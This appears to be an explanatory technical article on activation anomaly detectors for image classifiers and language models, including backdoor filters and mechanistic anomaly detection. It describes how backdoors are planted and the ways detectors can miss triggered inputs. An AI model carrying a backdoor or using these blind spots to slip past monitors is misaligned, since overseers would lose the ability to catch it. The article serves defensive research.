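# Carrying activation anomaly detectors from image classifiers to language models

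## How do activation anomaly detectors work on image classifiers?

An activation anomaly detector is a program that flags inputs that a neural network processes in an unusual way. It checks whether the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer resemble those it computes on ordinary inputs, not whether the answer is correct. Researchers built the main designs for image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". They wanted to catch pictures unlike anything in the training data and find malicious behaviour that an attacker had planted. Researchers have since applied the same designs to language models, partly for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produces by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted inputs.

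### Activations, scores and thresholds

A neural network processes an image in stages called layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are called activations. In a typical image classifier, the last layer before the output produces a few hundred activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. Training pushes apart the points for images with different labels, so pictures of cats land in one region and pictures of trucks in another.

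Fitting a detector requires a trusted set of inputs, on which the user assumes the model behaves normally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which a defender receives a finished model, knows nothing about its training, and has only a trusted set. The detector summarises the model's activations on the trusted set, then gives each new input an anomaly score that measures how far the input's activations depart from those of the trusted set. The user picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms.

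Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm would be. AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, or 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 1.0. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than anomalous ones. A high AUROC does not guarantee good performance at any particular threshold.

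A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which carry a separate vector for each token from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns each token's vector into a prediction, which is a list of probabilities for the next token. An image classifier produces one vector per layer and one class per input. Gemma 2-2B, a 26-layer language model that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested, produces 26 vectors per token, so a 200-token prompt produces 5,200. It also produces 200 predictions, none of which is a class in the image classifier's sense.

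### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed a class-conditional detector that much later work builds on. It fits a separate description of normal activations to each output class, and it works on a trained classifier without retraining.

The user runs the training images through the classifier and records the last-layer activations $f(x)$ for each. Averaging within each class $c$ gives a class mean. The user then pools every image's deviation from its own class mean into a single covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction:

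$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of image $i$, $N_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. For a new image $x$, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$s(x) = \min_c \,\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

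Mahalanobis distance is distance from a mean, measured in units of the data's own spread in each direction. Suppose an image's activations lie three units from the nearest class mean. If normal images vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 3, the squared distance is 1 and the image looks ordinary. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 36. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and call the result a confidence score, which leaves the ranking of images unchanged apart from its direction.)

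Algebra gives a reason to use one covariance for all classes. If each class's activations $f$ follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with its own mean and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, then by Bayes' rule the probability of each class has the form of a softmax, the formula a standard classifier uses to turn its last activations into class probabilities. This is because the term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ is identical for every class and cancels, which leaves an expression linear in $f$. A softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian classes, however, and Lee and colleagues said only that a trained network's activations might be Gaussian. As support, they assigned test images to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance and found that the accuracy matched the softmax classifier's.

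They made two additions to the bare score. One alters the image before scoring it, shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, s(x)\big)$$

In their experiments, the shift made normal and anomalous images easier to tell apart. The other addition repeats the procedure at several layers. Earlier layers of an image network produce a grid of values for each feature, so Lee and colleagues averaged each grid into one number. They fitted means and a covariance at each chosen layer and took a weighted sum of the layers' scores. They set the weights with a logistic regression trained on normal and anomalous validation images.

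Their best-known test used a 34-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the anomalies.

| Version of the score | AUROC | House numbers caught when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bare distance | 93.92% | 54.51% |
| With altered image | 98.30% | 92.26% |
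| With several layers | 98.37% | 91.45% |
| With both | 99.14% | 96.42% |

The detector in the first row missed almost half of the house numbers at a threshold that one might plausibly use, despite an AUROC of nearly 94%. Either addition eliminated most of those misses, but both needed tuning. Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images from each of the two datasets, so the tuning used examples of the kind of anomaly being tested. When they instead tuned with slightly distorted adversarial CIFAR-10 images in place of the house numbers, the full method's AUROC dropped to 95.5%. For the same type of network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it dropped from 98.4% to 84.4%. The lower figures are the better guide when one doesn't know in advance what the anomalies will look like.

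### Where the method stands now

The 2018 results are out of date. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a common benchmark to replace the mixture of datasets used in earlier papers. They tune detectors only on anomalies whose categories do not appear in the test, and they list Lee and colleagues among those who had tuned on test samples. They also separate far anomalies, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, from near anomalies, which resemble the training images. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the near anomalies come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain small pictures of everyday things but from other classes.

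In a comparison reported by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector reaches an AUROC of 58.7% on that near-distribution CIFAR-100 test. Nearest-neighbour scoring, which measures the distance to the closest stored training activations without computing class means, reaches 80.2%. The classifier's own top probability, a baseline that Lee and colleagues had beaten comfortably in 2018, reaches 80.3%. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the gap is smaller, with 84.2% for the Mahalanobis detector and 90.6% for nearest-neighbour scoring. Zhang and colleagues measured 46.3% for the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector on the near-distribution CIFAR-100 test, which is below chance.

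The Gaussian summary probably loses information that the activations contain. Nearest-neighbour scoring uses the same last layer and finds the anomalies far more often. A small change to the summary also improves detection. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance under one Gaussian fitted to all training activations regardless of class, which raises the score from 58.7% to 80.2% in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues.

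Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined where the Gaussian assumption fails in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. In networks where the method performs badly, the length of the activation vector varies far more, both within and between classes, than Gaussians with a shared covariance would allow. The Mahalanobis score rises with that length whether the image is normal or not, so the detector misses anomalous images with short vectors. Müller and Hein therefore rescale every vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians. With the threshold set so that 95% of normal images pass, rescaling reduced the share of anomalous images that also pass from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged across 44 networks. The rescaled version was the best method on 30 of them.

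Nearest-neighbour scoring averaged 48.9% in the same comparison, so even the unmodified Mahalanobis distance beat it on ImageNet, although nearest-neighbour scoring is clearly better on CIFAR-100. A detector's ranking on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of its ranking on another. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation set, compares 21 detectors and finds that a Mahalanobis-type score is either the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network. However, no combination of network and detector gets the false-positive rate below 64.4% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

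*MahaVar* (2026) scores an input by how much its distances to the class means vary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports strong detection with large pretrained vision networks and no class labels.

### Backdoors and poisoned training data

Unlike unfamiliar pictures, which turn up by accident, backdoors are planted deliberately. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an example that was already standard. An attacker takes pictures of stop signs with a special sticker on them, labels them as speed limits and adds them to the training data. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies those with the sticker as speed limits. The sticker is the trigger, the feature of an input that switches the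 backdoor on. This is a label-flip backdoor, which makes a classifier output a chosen wrong class when the trigger is present. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal it, because the test images do not contain the sticker.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that only 250 altered images in a dataset with 5,000 per class could make a network misclassify more than 90% of test images containing the trigger.

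The user fits the Mahalanobis detector to data they take to be clean, then scores new inputs as they arrive. Any poison in that data would pull the means and covariance towards the inputs the detector should flag. The two classic filters for poisoned data, spectral signatures and activation clustering, work without a trusted set. They search a training set that may already be contaminated for a minority of examples that do not belong, so that the user can remove or relabel them and train again. This search works on a whole collection at once and needs enough poisoned examples to form a pattern. Detectors that do have a trusted set can work online, scoring each input alone against that set, or offline, also using the unlabelled test inputs as a batch.

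Tran and colleagues' filter, spectral signatures, begins by training the network on the suspect data. It then takes one label at a time. For all images with that label, it collects the activations $R(x_i)$ from a late layer, subtracts their average $\bar{R}$, and finds the direction $v$ along which they vary most (the top singular vector of the centred activations). Each image gets the outlier score

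$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Under each label, the filter deletes the highest-scoring images, removing 1.5 times as many as the user thinks an attacker could have added. The user then retrains the network from scratch. A label with no poisoned images loses the same number of images, all of them clean.

The method works because poison adds variance in a particular direction. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images under one label be poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean activations of the clean and the poisoned images. The covariance of the mixture is then

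$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term stretches the data only along the line that joins the two means. If it is large enough, $v$ turns towards that line and the poisoned images lie at the far end. Tran and colleagues proved that a cut-off along $v$ separates the two groups, with less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of either on the wrong side, whenever $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of each group in any direction. At 5% poison, the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart to meet this condition, and the required distance grows as the poisoned fraction shrinks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a cut-off may still separate the groups when their means are closer.

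In one CIFAR-10 test, Tran and colleagues added 500 marked aeroplanes labelled as birds to the training data, and the network misclassified 89.8% of marked aeroplanes. Their spectral signatures filter missed 7 of the 500, and after retraining the rate fell to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned images the filter missed 57, but retraining still cut the rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, which fits their explanation that training amplifies any signal that helps predict the label, including the trigger. But in later tests, *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a competing defence, found that spectral signatures removed less than half of the poisoned images from an ImageNet dataset and less than 30% from a set of traffic signs, and that the backdoor survived retraining.

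Activation clustering, a filter by Chen and colleagues, relies on the idea that a classifier gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It also processes one class at a time. It records the activations of the last hidden layer, compresses them to about ten dimensions, and splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the split separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs, and Chen and colleagues report similar success on film reviews.

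K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the user still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The groups' relative size is a quick guide, because clean classes split roughly in half, at worst 70 to 30, while a poisoned class splits in proportion to the amount of poison. Chen and colleagues got better results from a slower check, in which they trained a new network without the suspect group and then had it classify that group. The new network mostly gives clean images their existing label. In the poisoned digit classes, it assigned at least 90% of the excluded images to the class the attacker had taken them from.

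Both filters depend on labels. A stop sign with a sticker stands out more among speed limit signs, where its false label puts it, than among other stop signs. When Chen and colleagues plotted the activations for one poisoned digit class, those of the poisoned images lay close to those of the digits the images really showed. The Mahalanobis detector may therefore miss some triggered images, because it measures the distance to the nearest class mean even when the network has chosen a different class. If a triggered stop sign's activations stayed near those of other stop signs, it could pass as normal while the network classified it as a speed limit sign.

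Recent versions keep the class-by-class procedure. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures label by label to models of program code. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two filters for medical images and converts each spectral score into a rank within its class, because raw scores are not comparable between classes. The combined method flags the smaller cluster only if it falls below a size limit, but still produces some false positives on clean data.

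The detectors can work on broad classes. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and added poisoned images of cars. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9, poisoned the merged class with three other digits, and separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with 99.9% accuracy. In both tests, every image still had a label, and the natural variation within the merged class was smaller than the gap between that class and the poison.

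## What replaces the class label when a model has no classes?

An anomaly detector for an image classifier uses the class label in two ways. It splits the trusted activations into compact groups by label, so that a simple description fits each group well. It also uses the label to pick the group in which an input that triggers a backdoor would stand out. The stop sign with a sticker, for example, would stand out among the speed limit signs.

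Spectral signatures and activation clustering need the class label for both purposes, but the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues needs it only to group activations.

A language model that writes free text has no class labels. Its trusted activations may still form groups, by language, topic or type of request, but nobody has labeled which group each activation belongs to. The simplest solution is a single-Gaussian detector, which fits one mean and one covariance to all trusted activations.

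### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes. On trusted inputs, one of its activations has a mean of −3 for one class and +3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. An anomalous input with an activation of 0 is six standard deviations from either class mean, so the class-conditional detector gives it a squared distance of 36.

Without labels, the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 9.25, of which 0.25 comes from the spread within classes and 9 from the gap between them. The anomaly is at the mean, so its squared distance is 0, while an input at the centre of either class has a squared distance of 9/9.25, or 0.97. The single-Gaussian detector therefore ranks the anomaly as more normal than the normal inputs, and no threshold can fix this.

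Suppose a second activation is unrelated to the class and centres on 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input that shifts it to 0.6 again moves it by six standard deviations, but this time both detectors detect the shift.

| Input (first activation, second activation) | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to the class the network chose | Squared distance under a single Gaussian |
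|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the right-hand class (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Between the classes (0, 0) | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Shifted in the narrow direction (3, 0.6) | 36 | 36 | 36.97 |
| Centre of the left-hand class, but classified as right-hand (−3, 0) | 0 | 144 | 0.97 |

Normal inputs average about 2 on all three scores, so 36 is far outside the normal range. The last row is the stop sign that the network classifies as a speed limit sign, even though the activations it produces fall among those of other stop signs. Only a score that takes the network's output into account can flag it, so splitting the activations into better groups would not help.

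More generally, if we rescale the activations of a classifier with $K$ classes so that they vary equally in every direction within each class, the class means differ in at most $K-1$ directions. In all other directions, the classes share one mean and one variance, so the class-conditional and single-Gaussian detectors compute identical distances. With ten classes and 512 activations, the detectors can disagree in at most nine of the 512 directions.

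### What happened when image detectors lost their labels

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested this on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the anomalies. They were puzzled that the class-conditional detector worked so well, since it assumes that every class has the same covariance. The last-layer activations of a classifier tend to spread out from the origin like spokes, each class in its own direction, which does not fit that assumption. They replaced the class means with one overall mean and computed

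$$s(x) = \big(f(x)-\hat\mu\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu\big), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu\big)^\top$$

The AUROC was 93.92%, the same as with class labels. With the altered image and several layers added, the two versions scored 99.10% and 99.14%.

To find out which parts of the Mahalanobis distance detect anomalies, they split it into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The squared distance is the sum of $y_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $y_i$ is the input's coordinate on component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along it, so they could compute a partial distance from any subset of components. Components 10 to 512 alone gave the class-conditional detector an AUROC of 94.05% and the single-Gaussian detector 93.94%.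 The first nine, which account for most of the variance, gave the class-conditional detector only 88.09%.

The components that best detect anomalies are nearly useless for classification. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a classifier on components 10 to 512 of the overall activations, it reached 20.5% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. A classifier trained on the first nine components reached 94.1%, as good as using all 512. The anomalies, which were images of house numbers, varied more than normal images even along the narrow components, like the input at (3, 0.6) in the table. Labels made no difference to detection because the anomalies stood out in directions that the classes share.

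In some of Kamoi and Kobayashi's other tests, dropping the class labels made detection worse. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it, which should leave the image close to the border between two classes. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, dropping the labels reduced the AUROC on DeepFool images from 85.3% to 73.5%. For the CIFAR-10 network, which has a tenth as many classes, the AUROC fell only from 91.4% to 91.0%. In other tests, detection was better without the labels. When the CIFAR-100 detectors were tuned on house numbers and then tested on Tiny ImageNet, the class-conditional version scored 58.4% and the single-Gaussian version, which doesn't use labels, scored 85.1%.

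House numbers look very different from the photographs in CIFAR-10. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with anomalies that resemble the training images, and the single Gaussian did much worse. The table shows their results alongside Kamoi and Kobayashi's, which come from a different network.

| Training images | Anomalies | Class-conditional AUROC | Single-Gaussian AUROC |
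|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 83.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 52.88% |

In the last row, the single-Gaussian detector is barely better than guessing. Ren, Fort and colleagues found that these anomalies differ from normal images mainly along the 120 or so directions with the largest variance, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers stood out along directions with small variance. An unfamiliar animal probably activates the same features as familiar animals, but in an unusual combination, so its activations fall somewhere between those of the known classes.

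### When the result should carry over to text

A single Gaussian should work on a language model if both the anomaly moves the activations in directions where trusted inputs hardly vary, and the differences between groups of trusted inputs take up few of the available directions.

Whether an anomaly meets the first condition depends on the backdoor. A strange string of characters used as a trigger probably produces activations unlike any in the trusted set, but an ordinary phrase that triggers an ordinary-looking answer may only recombine features that trusted inputs also activate.

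The second condition is harder to check because nobody knows how many groups a language model's activations form. With ten classes, differences between the class means can make the single Gaussian too wide in at most nine directions, and with a hundred classes, in at most 99. If prompts differ by language, subject, format and tone, the differences between groups could span a large share of the space, and the single Gaussian would then be too wide in most directions. In the table above, removing the labels lowered AUROC by 4.7 points with ten classes and by 22 points with a hundred. This is consistent with the single Gaussian doing worse as the number of groups grows, but the two rows also use different anomalies.

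Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, call scoring by class "a priori impossible" for text generation, since one would have to treat every token as a class or find some other, unknown set of classes. They plotted the activations of translation models along the two largest principal components and found several clusters, with the overall mean between them. In their tests on closely related languages, such as Catalan sentences given to a model that translates Spanish, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 70%, compared with 85% for a score based only on how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were.

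This is weaker evidence against the single Gaussian than it appears. A plot of the two largest components shows the directions in which groups differ most, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's detector worked without those directions. The competing score also uses different information, so its better performance does not show that the clusters caused the Mahalanobis detector's errors. Darrin and colleagues also tested a different task, giving a chatbot a kind of conversation it was not built for, and found that the Mahalanobis distance clearly beat their own scores that use no trusted set.

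A more direct test keeps the activations fixed and replaces the single Gaussian with a model that allows several groups. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) did this in *How is BERT surprised?* with three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They fitted a single Gaussian to the token activations from 1,000 ordinary English sentences and scored pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one with an error such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". With RoBERTa, the faulty sentence scored as more anomalous in 83% of pairs. They also tried mixtures of several Gaussians and one-class support vector machines, which draw a flexible boundary around the normal data, but neither improved accuracy significantly.

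Their test favoured the single Gaussian, however, because the two sentences in a pair share almost all their words, so comparing their scores largely cancels any effect of topic or style. A detector in use has to compare each new prompt with a fixed threshold, so a prompt from a rare but harmless group can score higher than an anomaly from a common group. Li and colleagues saw a version of this in the lower layers, where common words lay near the centre of the Gaussian and rare words towards its edge, so a word could score high just because it was rare.

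Another option is to use safety labels as the classes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this for a guardrail model, which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It averages the token activations from the second-to-last layer and applies Lee and colleagues' detector to the result. The two classes are very broad because safe prompts alone may cover every topic that users ask about, so much of the variation between topics remains inside each class. Like the original detector, *AdaptiveGuard* would also fail to flag an unsafe prompt that the guardrail model had classified as safe if the prompt's activations were close to those of other unsafe prompts.

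### Subtracting a background

The relative Mahalanobis distance comes from Ren, Fort and colleagues, who designed it for near anomalies. In its formula, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma$ are the usual class means and shared covariance, while $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe the background, a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_k \Big[\big(f(x)-\mu_k\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_k\big)\Big] - \big(f(x)-\mu_0\big)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

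Up to constants, this compares how probable the activations are under the best-fitting class with how probable they are under the background. The background is included because directions in which an anomaly looks normal still add noise to its score. Ren, Fort and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. Two normal classes centre on −1 and +1 in the first dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the anomalies centre on −3 and +3. The other 1,023 dimensions are noise with the same distribution for normal points and anomalies.

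In the first dimension, an anomaly lies eight standard deviations from the nearer class, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The noise dimensions add an average of about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. The anomaly's extra 64 is therefore not much larger than the chance differences between inputs, and the AUROC is only 83.13%, even though the first dimension alone separates the two groups almost perfectly. The relative distance subtracts one distance from another, and the noise terms appear in both, so they cancel and the AUROC rises to 100%.

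With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01%. A more flexible density model that replaced the class Gaussians but used no background reached only 76.10%. So on this test, noise from uninformative directions seems to have hurt detection more than the Gaussian shape did.

Relative distance helps detect anomalies that fall between known groups, but the cancellation can make detection worse when anomalies appear somewhere new. In the worked example, an input between the two classes gets a relative score of 36 − 0, which is high, as it should be. An input at (3, 0.6), shifted in the narrow direction, gets 36 − 36.97, or −0.97, the same score as an input at the centre of the class. The relative distance removes every direction in which the classes share a mean and a variance, and those are the directions that let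 Kamoi and Kobayashi detect house numbers without labels.

Ren, Fort and colleagues also tested the relative distance on text. The task was to classify requests to a virtual assistant by intent, and requests outside the known intents were the anomalies. Before BERT was trained on this task, its activations gave an AUROC of 75.48% with the plain distance and 91.98% with the relative distance. After training, the plain distance reached 97.92% and the relative distance 97.62%, so the relative distance no longer helped. They suggest that training on the task removes most of the features that don't help tell inputs apart. This test still had labels, because each known request belonged to one intent.

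### A background for generated text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended the idea to summarization and translation models. These models have no classes, so for the first half of the score they fitted one Gaussian to the model's own training domain. They took the background from a much broader collection of text.

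Their models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. For each example they averaged the encoder's final-layer vectors over the input tokens to get an input embedding $z$, and averaged the decoder's final-layer vectors over the output tokens to get an output embedding $w$. The input score is

$$s_{\text{in}} = (z-\mu^z)^\top(\Sigma^z)^{-1}(z-\mu^z) - (z-\mu_0^z)^\top(\Sigma_0^z)^{-1}(z-\mu_0^z)$$

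where $\mu^z$ and $\Sigma^z$ come from the training domain and $\mu_0^z$ and $\Sigma_0^z$ from the background. The output score has the same form with $w$ in place of $z$. For the output score, they fitted the training-domain Gaussian to reference outputs, such as summaries written by people, and the background Gaussian to text that the model itself wrote for the background inputs. This avoids the need for reference outputs there. It also puts the model's typical failures on unfamiliar input into the background, which sharpens the contrast.

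They trained the summarisation model on BBC news articles, then fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 of these articles and the other to 10,000 web documents. For an English-to-French translation model, they used 100,000 sentence pairs from the training data and 100,000 from a web collection. The table gives AUROCs for some of their tests. Their baseline is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own output.

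| Anomalous data | Input, plain | Input, relative | Output, plain | Output, relative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 42.4% |
| Summaries: 38 news publications | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% | 66.5% |
| Summaries: Reddit stories | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| Translation: 2014 news test set | 53.4% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 78.6% | 57.0% |
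| Translation: Koran | 73.7% | 95.7% | 83.8% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Translation: law | 51.1% | 38.9% | 48.2% | 35.5% | 39.2% |

Subtracting the background helps most where the plain distance is weak. It adds 18 points for the input embeddings of CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only two for those of Reddit stories, which the plain distance already separates well. The output embeddings are much better than the input embeddings at picking out CNN and Daily Mail articles. CNN articles read much like BBC articles, but the model often summarized them badly, and a common failure was writing "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. Perplexity scored below 50% on this test, so the model tended to assign higher probability to its summaries of unfamiliar articles than to its summaries of familiar ones.

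The legal texts are the exception. Both relative scores fell well below chance on them, meaning that legal sentences scored as more typical of the training domain than held-out sentences from that domain. Ren, Luo and colleagues found that the legal texts shared more individual words (48.8%) with the training data than any other test set did. A relative score measures whether text is closer to the training domain than to the web at large, so legal text can score as typical while being unusual in other respects.

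With a background set, one can also train an ordinary classifier to tell it apart from the training domain. Ren, Luo and colleagues did this with logistic regression on the same embeddings. The classifier reached 99.7% on the input embeddings for CNN and Daily Mail articles, against 82.8% for the relative distance. But the relative distance was better at grading. It scored other news sources between BBC articles and casual dialogue, while the classifier's scores for news and dialogue largely overlapped.

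Neither term in this score restores the groups that class labels provided. In the worked example, suppose the trusted set still forms clusters at −3 and +3, and add a broad background with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The anomaly at 0 scores 0 − 0 = 0, while a normal input at 3 scores 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88, so the anomaly still looks more normal. Subtracting the background term removes variation that all text shares, which helps when the trusted domain is narrow, as with BBC articles. A general chat model's trusted set is nearly as varied as the web, so the two terms nearly cancel.

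Scoring the output embedding also doesn't restore the link between input and output that the class label provided. The two Gaussians check separately whether the input is ordinary and whether the output is. If a backdoor made a translation model respond to an ordinary sentence with a fluent translation of a different one, both checks could pass. To flag the mismatch, a detector would have to describe which outputs normally go with which inputs, as a class label did for stop signs.

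### A background from the same data

A relative score can also do without a second dataset. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted to flag harmful requests to a chat assistant using only ordinary, helpful conversations as the trusted set. Because these conversations do not fall into meaningful classes, they proposed a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. It uses one mean $\mu$ and two covariances, the full matrix $\Sigma$ and a copy $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ that keeps each activation's variance but sets all correlations between activations to zero:

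$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector of a prompt at one layer. The score is high when an input breaks the usual correlations. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input at (1, −1) has a full distance of 20 and a diagonal distance of 2, so its score is 18. An input at (3, 3) is more extreme in each activation but follows the usual pattern. Its full distance is 9.5 and its diagonal distance is 18, so its score is −8.5, below the average of 0 for normal inputs. The simplified score can therefore miss an anomaly that exaggerates a normal pattern. If the activations are uncorrelated, as in the two-cluster example, the full and diagonal distances are equal and every input scores 0.

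On Bai and colleagues' intended task, the simplified score worked better than the plain single-Gaussian distance at every layer of every model they tested. The best AUROC was about 85%, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. A few labelled examples helped more than a better distance did. When Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations with only ten harmful prompts added, the AUROC rose to 94%, and it reached 86% even for a model with 13 million parameters. But such a classifier needs examples of the anomaly, which a defender against an unknown backdoor does not have.

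The simplified score did not keep this advantage on quirky models, which are language models fine-tuned to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that they dropped the score after it performed poorly compared with the plain Mahalanobis distance in preliminary experiments. They add that Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had found the same in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. Belrose worked on both papers, so the two results are not fully independent.

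The tasks differ in ways that could explain the reversal. Harmful requests are about different subjects from helpful ones, and may combine features that rarely occur together in the trusted set. In a quirky model, the anomalous prompts contain the same kinds of question as the trusted ones, and the main visible difference is the name of a character. If that name shifts a few activations without changing the correlations between them, the plain distance would include the shift, while the simplified score would subtract much of it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

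### Comparing an input with its neighbours

A detector can avoid describing groups altogether. The local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander introduced in 2000, asks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. The user stores the activations of all trusted inputs and chooses a number of neighbours $k$. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ trusted points nearest to $x$, let $d(x,o)$ be the distance from $x$ to a point $o$, and let $d_k(o)$ be the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The local density around $x$ and the outlier factor are then

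$$\rho_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)} \max\{d_k(o),\, d(x,o)\}\right]^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}$$

The maximum in the first formula prevents very small distances from producing huge densities. A factor near 1 means that the input is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger factor marks an outlier. If the nearest trusted points to the anomaly at 0, between the two clusters, lie about 1.5 away, and those points lie about 0.1 from their own neighbours, the anomaly's factor is roughly 15. The detector flags it without needing the number of clusters as an input.

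Because the factor is a ratio, it also works when some groups are denser than others. Near-identical requests to fix a line of code might form a dense cluster and open-ended conversation a loose one. A distance that is normal in the loose cluster would be suspicious in the dense one, but plain nearest-neighbour scoring gives it the same score in both.

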